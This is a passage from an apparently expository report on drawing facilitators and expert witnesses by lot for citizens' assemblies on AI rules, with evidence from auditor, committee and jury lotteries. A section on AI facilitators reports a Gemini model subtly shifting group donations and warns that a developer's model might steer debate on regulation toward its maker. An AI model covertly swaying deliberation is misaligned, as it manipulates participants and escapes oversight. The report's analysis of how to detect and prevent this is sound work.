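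Random table assignment stops the organiser from sending a biased facilitator to the table with the most doubters. Rotation also means that no table depends on one person throughout, and members can compare facilitators and may notice if one behaves oddly. But a biased facilitator who rotates through six tables spends a short time with all 60 members instead of a long time with 10. If influence builds up slowly, this changes about as many votes as staying at one table. If one session is enough to change a member's mind for good, the facilitator can influence the whole assembly. The Yale facilitators had an effect in only 15 minutes, though nobody checked how long it lasted.

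If the whole team has had the same biased briefing, random assignment and rotation don't help. Drawing from the wide pool does, because on average only 1.2 of the six places would go to the firm's six people.

### How a contractor becomes the pool compiler

Assigning facilitators to tables by lot costs almost nothing, since the organiser hires the same firm as before. But that one firm also compiles the pool of facilitators. Before any draw, it has decided whom to employ, how to train them and what to put in the guide they use at the tables. It may also have designed the whole event, as Demoscan did for the Swiss assembly of 2025. A firm that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass the organiser, and its staff may act on that without being told. If the firm also runs workshops for AI companies, the whole team could have a tie to a developer.

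An organiser could instead hire one contractor to design the event and draw the facilitators from several sources, with no more than two from any employer. Some countries have plenty of freelancers. For *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) searched one website in February 2025 and found 316 people in the United States who offered to facilitate meetings. The middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, so six facilitators for four days would typically cost between $36,000 and $72,000. Many may have run only business meetings, so the compiler would need to check whether they could handle a public dispute.

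Even if facilitators are drawn by lot from a wide pool, whoever trains them could give them all the same slant. The organiser could publish the training materials and table guide in advance and let both developers and their critics object to them.

### Measuring a facilitator's influence

Random table assignment also lets an auditor look for bias afterwards, because the auditor can calculate how often one facilitator's tables would agree with each other by chance.

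Chance alone can produce large differences between tables in a small assembly. Suppose 60 members sit at six tables of ten, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, uninfluenced by the others. In about half of such assemblies, at least one table would split eight to two or more lopsidedly.

People who share a table also influence one another, so ten members of one table provide less information than ten people who have never met. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

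1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of people at each table, and *r* is the within-table correlation, which measures how much more alike people at the same table are than people at different tables. It is 0 if sharing a table makes no difference and 1 if everyone at a table always agrees. With tables of 10 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. The 60 members then provide as much information as about 41 independent people (60 / 1.45). A correlation of 0.2 would reduce that to about 21.

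An auditor can therefore detect only very large effects in one small assembly. Suppose the auditor already knows that three of the six facilitators favour developers, and compares their tables with the other three. With a correlation of 0.05 and a fairly even vote, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss an effect as large as the one at Yale. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 560 members, or more than nine assemblies of this size.

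The same correction slightly weakens the Yale result. Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 students as independent because they had been randomly assigned to groups, but students may have persuaded each other once they started talking. If the within-group correlation was 0.2, the effect of arguing for the long paper would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis, but it would remain significant in an analysis that accounts for what each student wanted beforehand.

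An auditor also has to distinguish a persuasive facilitator from a persuasive member, which is impossible if each facilitator has only one table. Sandefur and colleagues could not estimate each facilitator's separate influence because nobody led more than one session on the same topic. In São Tomé and Príncipe, some facilitators had several groups, so the researchers could look for patterns that recurred across a facilitator's groups. Rotation would allow a similar comparison if members answered a short survey after every session, although opinions formed at one session would carry over to the next.

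Recordings of the discussions might reveal more about a facilitator than votes do. Ten people at a table cast only ten votes on a proposal but make perhaps hundreds of remarks, and an auditor could count how often each facilitator interrupted critics of the industry or left their points out of the notes. A city that holds assemblies regularly could also combine results for the same facilitators over several years.

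### Skill, language and teamwork

Drawing facilitators by lot from a wide pool puts the quality of facilitation at more risk than assigning them to tables by lot. In the DemocracyNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) write that too few people have the skills to meet demand. Facilitators have to keep time, draw out quiet members, notice imbalances of power and leave room for silence, often all at once. They also have to cope when a member bursts into tears, which is relatively frequent, according to the paper. A pool large enough for a meaningful lottery may include people who have never dealt with this.

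Language requirements can make the pool of facilitators much smaller. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a 40-member assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that worked in seven languages. An organiser there would need a separate draw for each language that required a facilitator, and if only one qualified candidate spoke a language, there would be no one else to choose from. Facilitators could rotate only between tables whose languages they spoke.

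A team that has worked together also knows how to take comparable notes and merge the proposals of six tables overnight. Strangers would need some joint training first. Rotation has drawbacks too, because each new facilitator has to catch up on the discussion, and a shy member who has started to trust one facilitator may go quiet with the next. Rotating facilitators only when the topic changes would reduce this problem.

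For many assemblies, it is probably good enough to hire an experienced team of facilitators and assign them to tables by lot. Organizers of an assembly on rules for AI developers have more reason to pay for a mixed pool of facilitators, especially if the available firms also work for those developers.

### Software as the facilitator

Software could ease the shortage of facilitators, and some organisers already use it. On Stanford's online platform, everyone in a small group gets the same speaking time and has to stop when it runs out. Chwalisz and colleagues object that some people need longer than others to make a point, and that a rigid limit could make them anxious or silence them.

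Even a simple rule about turns can affect the result. Spada and Vreeland told some of the Yale groups, chosen at random, that nobody could speak for more than a minute at a time, or speak again until everyone had had a chance to. In the first discussion, this raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the facilitator said, but it had no significant effect in the second.

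Other tools take over some of the writing. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses a language model to draft and revise a statement that a group might agree on. This saves time, but it gives the software much of a facilitator's power over wording. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that members may lose their sense of ownership if a machine makes sense of the discussion for them. They prefer tools that help people do the work themselves, such as private prompts that show an inexperienced facilitator which members haven't spoken yet. Such prompts could also enlarge the lottery pool by making more people competent to facilitate.

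In Esch-sur-Alzette, a tool called Dembrane gave members a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it. Jorim Theuns, one of the paper's four authors, co-founded Dembrane and so has an interest in its success.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models help groups make better decisions. Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 281 groups of five to choose the best host city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts split among the members. Some groups had no facilitator, some had an untrained human and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o led members to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

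Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success using the newer GPT-5 on a similar task, in which 138 groups of three chose the best candidate for a job. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Without being told which candidate was best, it raised the share of groups that unanimously made the right choice from 33 to 57 per cent. The newer model may not be the whole reason for the better result, because the studies also differed in group size and in how the model intervened. Both tasks also had a correct answer, which questions about an AI system's values usually do not.

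### When the facilitator is a developer's own model

An experiment on charitable giving shows how a model that facilitates a discussion could influence the group's decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide money between charities after a five-minute text discussion. The main comparison involved 675 people. Some groups had no facilitator, and others had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of two sets of instructions. Groups with the model gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, depending on the instructions. This analysis was exploratory. The model did not significantly change how much members agreed with one another.

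Nobody had told the model to disfavour that charity. Judging from the transcripts, it seems to have made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating and formalising the splits that members suggested. Neutral facilitators normally summarise too, so a check for openly partisan remarks would have missed this. Asking the participants would not have revealed it either. They tended to prefer having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although members did not share speaking turns any more evenly.

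The experiment's designers, all at Google DeepMind, used one model partly to avoid differences between facilitators. Using one model in an assembly would make it pointless to assign facilitators to tables at random, because every table would get the same facilitator with the same tendencies. Comparing tables could not reveal a bias they all shared.

An organiser could instead draw each table's model from a pool of models from several developers. Parisi and colleagues did something close to this in a smaller experiment with 204 people, in which each group worked with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in random order. The Google and OpenAI models wrote roughly five times as many words as the group's three members combined, while Anthropic's wrote less than twice as many.

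A draw among these models would stop any one company from supplying every facilitator. But if the question were whether AI developers should face compulsory safety tests, all three companies would have a stake in the answer, so the pool would also need models from public institutions, or some tables would need human facilitators. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend public models such as Spain's ALIA for a different reason. Without them, assemblies could come to depend on a few companies that control access and set prices.

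The organiser could also test the candidate models beforehand. For *DeliberationBench*, researchers randomly assigned people to chat with different models about policy proposals, while a control group chatted about travel. A similar trial with small groups could show whether a model tends to move opinion on AI regulation in its developer's favour. None of the facilitation experiments cited here tested that, because their groups discussed charities, job candidates and host cities.

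Whoever writes the model's instructions has much the same power as whoever writes a human facilitator's script. Córdova and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how useful each possible intervention would be on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model stayed silent unless one scored above 70. An organiser who uses such a system should publish the model's name, version and full instructions before the assembly starts, and leave them unchanged once it does. For an assembly on AI developers, it would be safer to limit their models to tasks such as transcription and translation, and have people check the results.

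## What happened where other institutions assigned experts at random

Evidence on how expert lotteries work in practice has to come from outside mini-publics. Several governments have drawn auditors, professors or ethics committees by lot, often because the people under scrutiny had been choosing who scrutinised them. An organiser that picks the witnesses for an assembly on its own policy or product is in a similar position.

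### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

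Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports. These safeguards still let factories hire their own auditors.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

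- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

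Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some of the factories under the old system. They found that 56 per cent of readings there were within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. Under the new system, the gap was about five percentage points instead of 29.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. The experiment therefore made existing auditors more honest, rather than only replacing bad auditors with good ones.

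About six months after the last audits, factories in the treated group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit.

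Random assignment was introduced together with the other changes, so nobody can say how much it contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee is too low, and a well-paid auditor can take a bribe if nobody checks the work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with some checks. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

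An organiser who adopted only the lottery would be copying one of the four changes, and for some witnesses it might be the least important. The Gujarat auditors became more honest once the factory could no longer hire, pay or dismiss them. An engineer from an AI company who speaks at an assembly still works for the company afterwards, even if chosen by lot.

India has since written random assignment into its national rules on environmental audits, issued in August 2025. The rules left the details of the draw and the fees to later guidelines, according to BMP's *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for pooling the fees as well, so that companies do not pay their own auditors.

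### Municipal auditors in Italy

Italy came closer to isolating the effect of the lottery. Italian municipalities must have their budgets reviewed by outside accountants, three in those with more than 15,000 inhabitants and one in most others. The local council used to choose them, which in practice meant the mayor did. During the European debt crisis of 2011, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw to tighten control of local finances. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same.

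Any certified public accountant with enough experience can join the list, and larger municipalities require more experience. For each post, the local office of the interior ministry draws three names in order. The municipality must appoint the first person drawn, or the second if the first declines or is ineligible. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that about 20 per cent of those drawn first refused, mostly because they lived far away, and that fewer than 3 per cent of municipalities needed a new draw. The organisers of the Scottish wind farm juries had far more trouble, but they were asking people to give up a Saturday unpaid, whereas the Italian auditors get a paid three-year post.

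The draw broke up many local relationships. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7 per cent had the same surname as a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were about 1 per cent or less. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57 to 1 per cent.

Municipalities switched to the draw when their current auditor's three-year term ended, which happened at different times between December 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. Net budget surpluses rose by €16 per resident, or about 8 per cent, and debt repayments by a similar percentage. Revenue from the local tax on property other than owner-occupied homes rose by more than 20 per cent. Tax rates hardly changed, so municipalities were probably taxing property they had previously missed or ignored.

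Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and got the opposite result. Reported surpluses fell after the draw, and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress. They conclude that auditors chosen by lot no longer helped mayors hide bad figures. As a check, they used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, a pattern that invented figures tend not to follow. The draw made no difference to this measure nationally, but signs of manipulation decreased in central and southern Italy.

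Vannutelli reran their analysis and attributes the disagreement mainly to their including five regions with special autonomy, which the reform did not cover. That may be right, but it is awkward that one team counts higher surpluses as a success for the lottery and the other counts lower ones. A surplus can rise because an auditor enforces the rules or fall because an auditor exposes false accounts, so its direction alone is weak evidence about honesty.

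Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *The value of information for regulatory enforcement*, avoid this problem by counting the financial irregularities that auditors reported. Auditors reported more of them after the change to random assignment. The increase was greater in municipalities at high risk of default and in places where auditors had previously had stronger local ties. Judges at the national audit court then took more action, especially against the high-risk municipalities. This is the best evidence so far that drawing experts by lot can make them more independent without changing how they are paid.

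But the reform also ended auditors' hope of reappointment and let in almost 14,000 accountants who had never audited a municipality. Vannutelli found signs that both changes mattered. Finances improved more where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and so still had a reason to please the mayor. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came in places that drew a newcomer. But the reform also had a clear effect in larger municipalities, which could only draw people who had audited a municipality before.

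The end of reappointment is more relevant to facilitators than to expert witnesses, because facilitation firms depend on repeat business and few witnesses do. If an organiser drew facilitators by lot from a wide pool, as the Italian government did with auditors, pleasing the organiser would do little to help a firm get its next job.

In a newer version of the analysis, Vannutelli found that the financial gains under the lottery were larger when the auditor had more expertise. A draw that selected independent but poorly qualified people would lose part of the benefit.

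Staggered terms may be a simpler way than a draw to reduce a mayor's influence over the auditor. Mayors serve for five years and auditors for three, so even before the reform some mayors spent part of their term with an auditor they had not chosen. Vannutelli found that municipalities ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in the years when the mayor had chosen the auditor. The draw had about twice as large an effect on surpluses as the staggered terms. An assembly organiser could stagger appointments by having last year's advisory group choose this year's witnesses, although that would require a standing assembly.

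In December 2019, Italian councils regained the right to appoint the president of three-member municipal audit boards, while the other two members were still drawn by lot. The accountants' associations ADC and ANC called this an unreasonable step backwards in *Revisori enti locali via il sorteggio, per il presidente torna la nomina* (2019). An organiser of an AI assembly could likewise draw the witnesses by lot but hand-pick the expert lead who plans the programme.

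### Promotion committees in Spain

For four years in the 2000s, Spain decided academic promotions and senior appointments through national competitions. According to Inside Higher Ed, the members of each committee were chosen at random from qualified academics. The random selection gave two economists an unusual way to measure favouritism.

Normally it is hard to tell whether a friend on the committee helps a candidate. Strong candidates tend to know more senior people, so they might have succeeded anyway, and an influential friend might arrange to be on the committee. A lottery removes both problems. For example, two equally good candidates might each have one former co-author among 30 eligible evaluators, and the draw for seven places might select only the first candidate's co-author. If candidates whose co-author was drawn win promotion more often across hundreds of such cases, the connection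 must be the reason.

Candidates with connections on the committee succeeded more often. In their working paper *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues estimated that having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as an increase of one standard deviation in research output. On a bell curve, that is the gap between a candidate with average output and one with more than about five in six candidates. A weaker connection, such as an evaluator who had once examined the candidate's thesis, helped about a quarter as much.

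Evaluators may promote acquaintances out of favouritism, or because they know things about them that aren't on the CV. To separate the two explanations, Zinovyeva and Bagues looked at how good the promoted candidates' research was. In an October 2012 draft, they found that candidates promoted with the help of a weak connection went on to be more productive than others who won promotion, so those evaluators had probably used real information. Candidates promoted with the help of a strong connection had worse research records. In the published version (2015), they conclude that bias outweighs information when the evaluator is a candidate's adviser, colleague or co-author.

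Evaluators therefore still favoured people close to them under the lottery. Chance decided which candidates benefited, but those with more connections in the pool had better odds. In the invented example, a candidate with one co-author among the 30 eligible evaluators has a 23 per cent chance that this person will be on the committee. A candidate with six co-authors in the pool has an 83 per cent chance that at least one will be. An AI company that has funded or employed a large share of a pool would have the same advantage over a small campaign group.

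The Spanish results suggest combining a draw with a rule against close ties. If an assembly will discuss one company's safety tests, the organiser could exclude that company's recent employees from the draw on that topic, but keep people who have only met its staff at conferences or reviewed its work. Barring everyone with any connection would lose the useful information that Zinovyeva and Bagues found in weaker ties.

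Their method compares candidates who all faced randomly drawn committees, so it cannot show whether hand-picked committees had been worse. That would require comparing similar competitions from before and after the lottery was introduced. Italy also chose the committees by lot for the national academic qualification it launched in 2012, but a simple before-and-after comparison is difficult because the qualification itself was new.

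### Ethics committees in France

Before a clinical trial can start in France, an ethics committee has to review it, partly to ensure that patients receive reliable and understandable information. The company or hospital behind the trial used to choose the committee. A 2012 law replaced this choice with a draw among the country's 39 committees, but the change took effect only after a decree in 2016. According to a report by the lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale, the draw was meant to prevent conflicts of interest and share the work more evenly.

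Complaints soon followed, especially from cancer specialists. According to the Sénat, the upper house, cancer research accounted for most clinical trials in France in 2017. Not every committee had a member who knew the field. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin cited a survey by Leem, the pharmaceutical industry's association, which found that expertise varied between committees. Leem's members had lost the right to choose their reviewers, so they had a motive to find fault with the draw. But legislators raised the same problem, and the Sénat also reported that the draw took no account of how busy each committee was.

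A sponsor that received an unfavourable opinion could ask for a second review, but the second committee was also chosen by lot. When members of the Assemblée nationale presented their bill to change the system, they objected that nothing guaranteed this committee's competence in the relevant specialty either.

In January 2018, *Amendement No 547* (Berta, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the lottery with a system that assigned each trial according to the nature of the research and the skills of the committee. The Assemblée rejected this. A later bill from the same centrist party kept the draw but restricted it to committees with the necessary expertise, and parliament passed an amended version on 2 October 2018. The final wording, quoted in AP-HP's *Loi n°2018-892 du 17 octobre 2018 relative à la désignation aléatoire* (2018), limits the draw to committees that are available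 and competent to examine the project.

The government then had to define "available". According to AP-HP's *Arrêté du 3 juin 2019 fixant les modalités de mise en œuvre* (2019), a committee must be able to meet between 21 and 30 days after the draw. Only committees that have not yet filled a minimum agenda of eight applications are entered in the draw.

These changes addressed the lack of expertise, but we can't tell from the complaints that led to them whether the original draw had made ethics reviews more independent. Limiting a draw to competent committees also has disadvantages. If only five of the 39 had the skills to review a certain kind of cancer trial, the chance that a sponsor's favourite among them would get it would rise from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent. Whoever decided which five were competent would also have some of the power that the sponsor used to have.

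An organiser of an AI assembly could easily repeat the original French mistake by holding a single draw from a general pool of AI experts. A specialist in chip supply might then have to explain how developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A separate draw for each topic would prevent this.

### Credit-rating agencies in the United States

In 2010, the US Congress considered a similar reform for credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The bank or company that issues a security usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists "ratings shopping" among the possible causes of inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, may have looked for the agency that offered the most favourable rating.

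An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have had a board choose which agency gave each of these securities its initial rating. The board could have done this by lottery. The Senate passed its bill with the amendment in May 2010, but the final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to study the subject first. The SEC would then have to set up the Senate's system unless it determined that an alternative would better serve investors and the public (U.S. Code, 2010).

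The SEC's staff reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, they considered three options: assigning the agencies, modifying an existing SEC programme, or changing how agencies earn their money. They recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step. Congress had given the SEC a way to avoid the decision, and the SEC never made it or set up the assignment system, so the lottery was never tried.

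Some critics disliked giving the government more influence over ratings. A commentator for the Center for Financial Stability saw the logic of an impartial process but was "extremely nervous" about a government-directed one. The concern is reasonable, since governments also issue and regulate debt. It applies to AI assemblies too, because a government that wants to attract AI companies would not be neutral when compiling the pool.

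The concentration of the industry would have been another obstacle. As of March 2024, the SEC recognised ten agencies, and three of them earned 91 per cent of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). An equal draw among all ten would send 70 per cent of the work to the seven smaller agencies, which together earn 9 per cent of the revenue and might not have the staff to do it. If the draw covered only the three large agencies, an issuer would get its favourite a third of the time. Duflo and colleagues gave more factories to larger audit firms, but weighting the draw by size would leave nearly all credit ratings with the same three companies. Specialists who have tested the most advanced AI models may be similarly concentrated in a few organisations.

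### What carries over to a mini-public

The cases differ in what they test. "Independence of pay" in the table means that the people under scrutiny no longer pay the expert.

| Case | Tests the lottery alone? | Tests independence of pay? | What the people drawn do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors, Gujarat | No, four changes came together | Yes, but not separately | Measure and report |
| Municipal auditors, Italy | Nearly, though reappointment also ended and newcomers joined | No | Check accounts and advise |
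| Promotion committees, Spain | No, it measures favouritism under a lottery | No | Judge candidates |
| Ethics committees, France | No, it shows practical problems but not the effect on independence | No | Judge proposed trials |
| Credit-rating agencies, US | No, the SEC never introduced it | No | Judge securities |

All these people assess something and report on it, as conference reviewers and treaty arbitrators do. An expert witness tries to inform or persuade the members, who judge for themselves. This makes a biased witness less dangerous in one respect, since members can question the witness and hear seven other witnesses, whereas a small Italian town has only one auditor. But bias is harder to detect in a witness, who may forecast, for example, that compulsory safety tests will slow down medical research. Nobody can check that forecast the way an engineering college can check a factory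 chimney, by going back and measuring it again.

The Italian auditors are the most like assembly witnesses, because their job includes advising the council and the council may reject their advice. However, the council should then justify its decision, and the auditor reports to a national court that can take action. Assembly witnesses have no such backing, so the Italian results may overstate what an independent adviser could achieve through advice alone.

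In Gujarat and Italy, the experts depended on the people who chose them, so assigning experts at random removed much of the pressure on them. An AI researcher probably depends more on an employer or funder than on an assembly's organiser, so choosing researchers by lot would remove less of the pressure.

In the four places that used a lottery, the people who ran it also had little say over who was eligible. The researchers in Gujarat invited every auditor with the right certificate. Italy's list was open to any certified accountant with enough experience, Spain drew from qualified academics, and France began with all 39 of its ethics committees. AI has no official licence or register of this kind, so someone would have to compile the pool for the assembly, knowing what question it would decide. These four cases provide no evidence about lotteries that draw from a pool compiled that way.

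## How a pool can be captured while the draw stays fair

Someone who compiles the pool and knows the assembly's question in advance might also know which answer the organiser wants. Critics can therefore argue that choosing expert witnesses by lottery would do more harm than choosing them openly.

Suppose an organiser draws eight witnesses from a list of sixty in front of an audience. Journalists check the draw, find it fair and report that chance chose the witnesses. But the person who compiled the list had already filled half of it with people who have ties to developers, through dozens of small judgements about relevance and competence that nobody watched. If the organiser had picked eight witnesses by hand and most leaned towards industry, anyone who objected would know whom to blame. After a draw, the organiser can point to the lottery, and the compiler can say that no one on the list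 was sure of a place. If the critics are right, the lottery leaves the influence intact and makes the panel look more impartial than a hand-picked one.

The Boston Review critic who feared that Guerrero's experts might be captured also expects industries to flood the agenda-setting stage with their own proposals. Industries could similarly flood an open call for experts with applicants.

### Filling the bags in Florence

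The Republic of Florence chose its highest officials by vetting and lottery from 1328. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure and what the Medici family did to it.

Neighbourhoods and guilds first submitted lists of citizens. A commission made up of the government of the day and 80 other prominent citizens then voted on each name. The names it approved went into separate bags for each office, neighbourhood and group of guilds, and the commission usually renewed this pool every five years. Terms of office lasted only two to four months, so a notary was constantly drawing new names while members of the government watched. The notary set aside anyone who had died, was too young, owed taxes or had recently held office. In the terms used for expert witnesses, this was a stratified draw from a vetted pool.

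Historians think the draws were random until at least the late 1420s. By then the banker Cosimo de' Medici had become the republic's largest lender during a run of expensive wars. In 1433 the lottery produced a government that included allies of the rival Albizzi family, and that government exiled Cosimo. A year later, a new draw brought in allies of the Medici, and the new government recalled Cosimo and exiled the head of the Albizzi, so both families had seen how much could depend on whose names were drawn.

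After his return, Cosimo took control of the city without formally changing its institutions or holding any office for long. Officials still drew names, but from entirely new bags that the Medici had ordered. According to the records, the notary had often drawn the names of dead men before this, because officials tended to merge old bags with new ones. Under the Medici this became much rarer. The notary drew more men too young to serve, because the regime padded the bags with people it wanted to mark out as future members of the elite.

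Belloc and colleagues compared how often each family's name was drawn between 1393 and 1479. Before 1427, only three of the families drawn unusually often belonged to a known faction, one on the Medici side and two against it. From 1427 to 1456, every family drawn unusually often belonged to the Medici network. The republic had paid lenders of all factions roughly the same interest before the capture, but afterwards it paid the Medici's supporters more.

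The Florentine records show whose names came out but not how honestly the notary drew them, so Florence is not a clear example of a fair draw from a captured pool. Belloc and colleagues conclude that the Medici compromised the randomness of the system. But the new bags could have produced much of the pattern without any cheating at the draw, because an honest notary will seldom draw an opponent from a bag that contains few of them.

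### Compilers who choose people they know

The person who compiles a list can bias it without any plan like Cosimo's. Under the "key man" system, officials relied on a few trusted local people to find jurors. Texas used this system for its grand juries, which decide whether to charge someone with a crime. A judge appointed three to five commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 people from different parts of the county. The judge then questioned the people on the list, and the first 12 who met the legal requirements became the grand jury. No lottery followed, so the commissioners' choices largely determined who served.

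A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American, in 1972. After his conviction, he challenged the system for choosing grand jurors. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population but only 39 per cent of the 870 people summoned as grand jurors over 11 years. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that this disparity was enough to presume intentional discrimination, and that Texas had failed to rebut the presumption.

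Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American, and the judge testified that he had tried to appoint more Mexican-Americans than members of other groups. The Court refused to assume that people never discriminate against their own group. A lower court had suggested a less deliberate explanation, that the commissioners came from the better-off classes and chose people like themselves. Either way, having Mexican-Americans on the commission did not make its list balanced. Similarly, putting two critics of the AI industry on a five-person selection committee would not guarantee a balanced pool.

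Medical researchers call the recruitment of like-minded experts "panel stacking". It can happen when professional bodies or journals publish consensus statements, in which a panel of experts votes on recommendations. For a statement in *Nature* on ending the public health threat from COVID-19, four co-chairs assembled a core group of 40 and knew 29 of them well. The core group proposed further members until the panel had 386.

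Critics of the statement found that at least 14 of the core group had publicly supported groups or open letters that called for eliminating the virus. At least 73 of the 367 panellists whose names were public had done the same, and only two of those 73 had disclosed it as a competing interest. The critics were not neutral either, since at least five of them had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against lockdowns. But they took their counts from public lists of names, which anyone can check.

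A lottery at the end would not have corrected this panel. Eight people drawn at random from the core group would have included 2.8 of the known advocates on average, the same 35 per cent as in the group. The critics want panels to review the evidence systematically before voting, recruit members openly, disclose advocacy as well as financial interests, and take explicit steps to avoid filling up with advocates of one view. They do not recommend random sampling. Compilers can fill a pool quickly by asking the first experts to suggest the rest, but according to the critics' account of stacking, people tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do.

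### Shopping for a pool

Disputes over internet addresses show what can happen when people assume a selection is random and nobody has to prove it. ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's naming system, lets trademark owners file complaints about addresses registered in bad faith. The complainant chooses one of several approved dispute services, and that service picks a panellist from its roster to judge the case, unless either party asks for a panel of three.

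*Fair.com?* (Geist, 2001) reviewed all 3,094 domain name dispute decisions up to July 2001. One service, the National Arbitration Forum, had 135 panellists, but six of them decided 53 per cent of its single-panellist cases. That was 512 cases out of 966, according to Geist's summary, reproduced in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased, by M.Geist* (McCullagh, 2001). An equal lottery would have given those six about 43 cases. Complainants won 94 per cent of the cases the six decided.

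Geist wrote that the allocation was supposed to be random. PR Newswire's *New Report* says that ICANN's rules did not expressly require this, although many practitioners believed that the allocation was random or ought to be. This gives some support to the fear that people will trust a lottery without looking into it, since here they trusted one that may never have existed. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum* quotes the service's defence that some panellists were far more available than others, while some refused most cases or had conflicts of interest. Availability could explain part of the concentration, but probably not a gap between 43 cases and 512.

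Geist also found that complainants won 83 per cent of cases before one panellist but only 60 per cent before three, where the service had less control over who sat. Defenders of the system replied that many single-panellist cases were easy because nobody had contested them. Geist then looked only at contested cases and found almost the same gap, with complainants winning 68 per cent before one panellist and 46 per cent before three. McCullagh (2002) posted this update in *ICANN roundup; study says domain name dispute process is biased*.

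This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the three-member panels probably heard closer cases, and complainants might have won fewer of those whoever decided them. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 90,153 disputes and found support for the idea that parties ask for three panellists when the outcome is uncertain.

The complainants' choice of service is more relevant to a mini-public than the choice of panellist. Geist found that 90 per cent of complainants went to the two services whose panellists ruled for complainants most often. Adjibi and colleagues found signs of this "forum shopping" in almost a third of the disputes they studied, mainly because lawyers who used several services tended to favour those where they had won more often.

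An AI assembly's organiser could shop in the same way. It might draw its witnesses from the EU's scientific panel, the UN's or a list kept by an engineering society. Even if each draw were fair, the organiser would still have influenced the result by choosing the list. If organisers paid to use such lists, the compilers would have a commercial reason to keep them happy. Adjibi and colleagues suggest assigning disputes to services at random. An organiser with several suitable pools could likewise choose between them by lottery, or draw a few witnesses from each.

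Reform has been slow in the domain-name system. A review team still disagreed in December 2025 about rotating panellists automatically, according to WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025). Some members thought that expertise, language and nationality should also count. Such rules would be easier to agree on before an assembly's first draw than after organisers and compilers had got used to their discretion.

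### The price of tilting a pool

In the earlier example, a panel of eight is drawn from a pool of 40 experts, 10 of whom have ties. If the compiler admits everyone who applies, an AI company could tilt that pool by encouraging more people with ties to apply, perhaps by forwarding the open call to researchers it funds.

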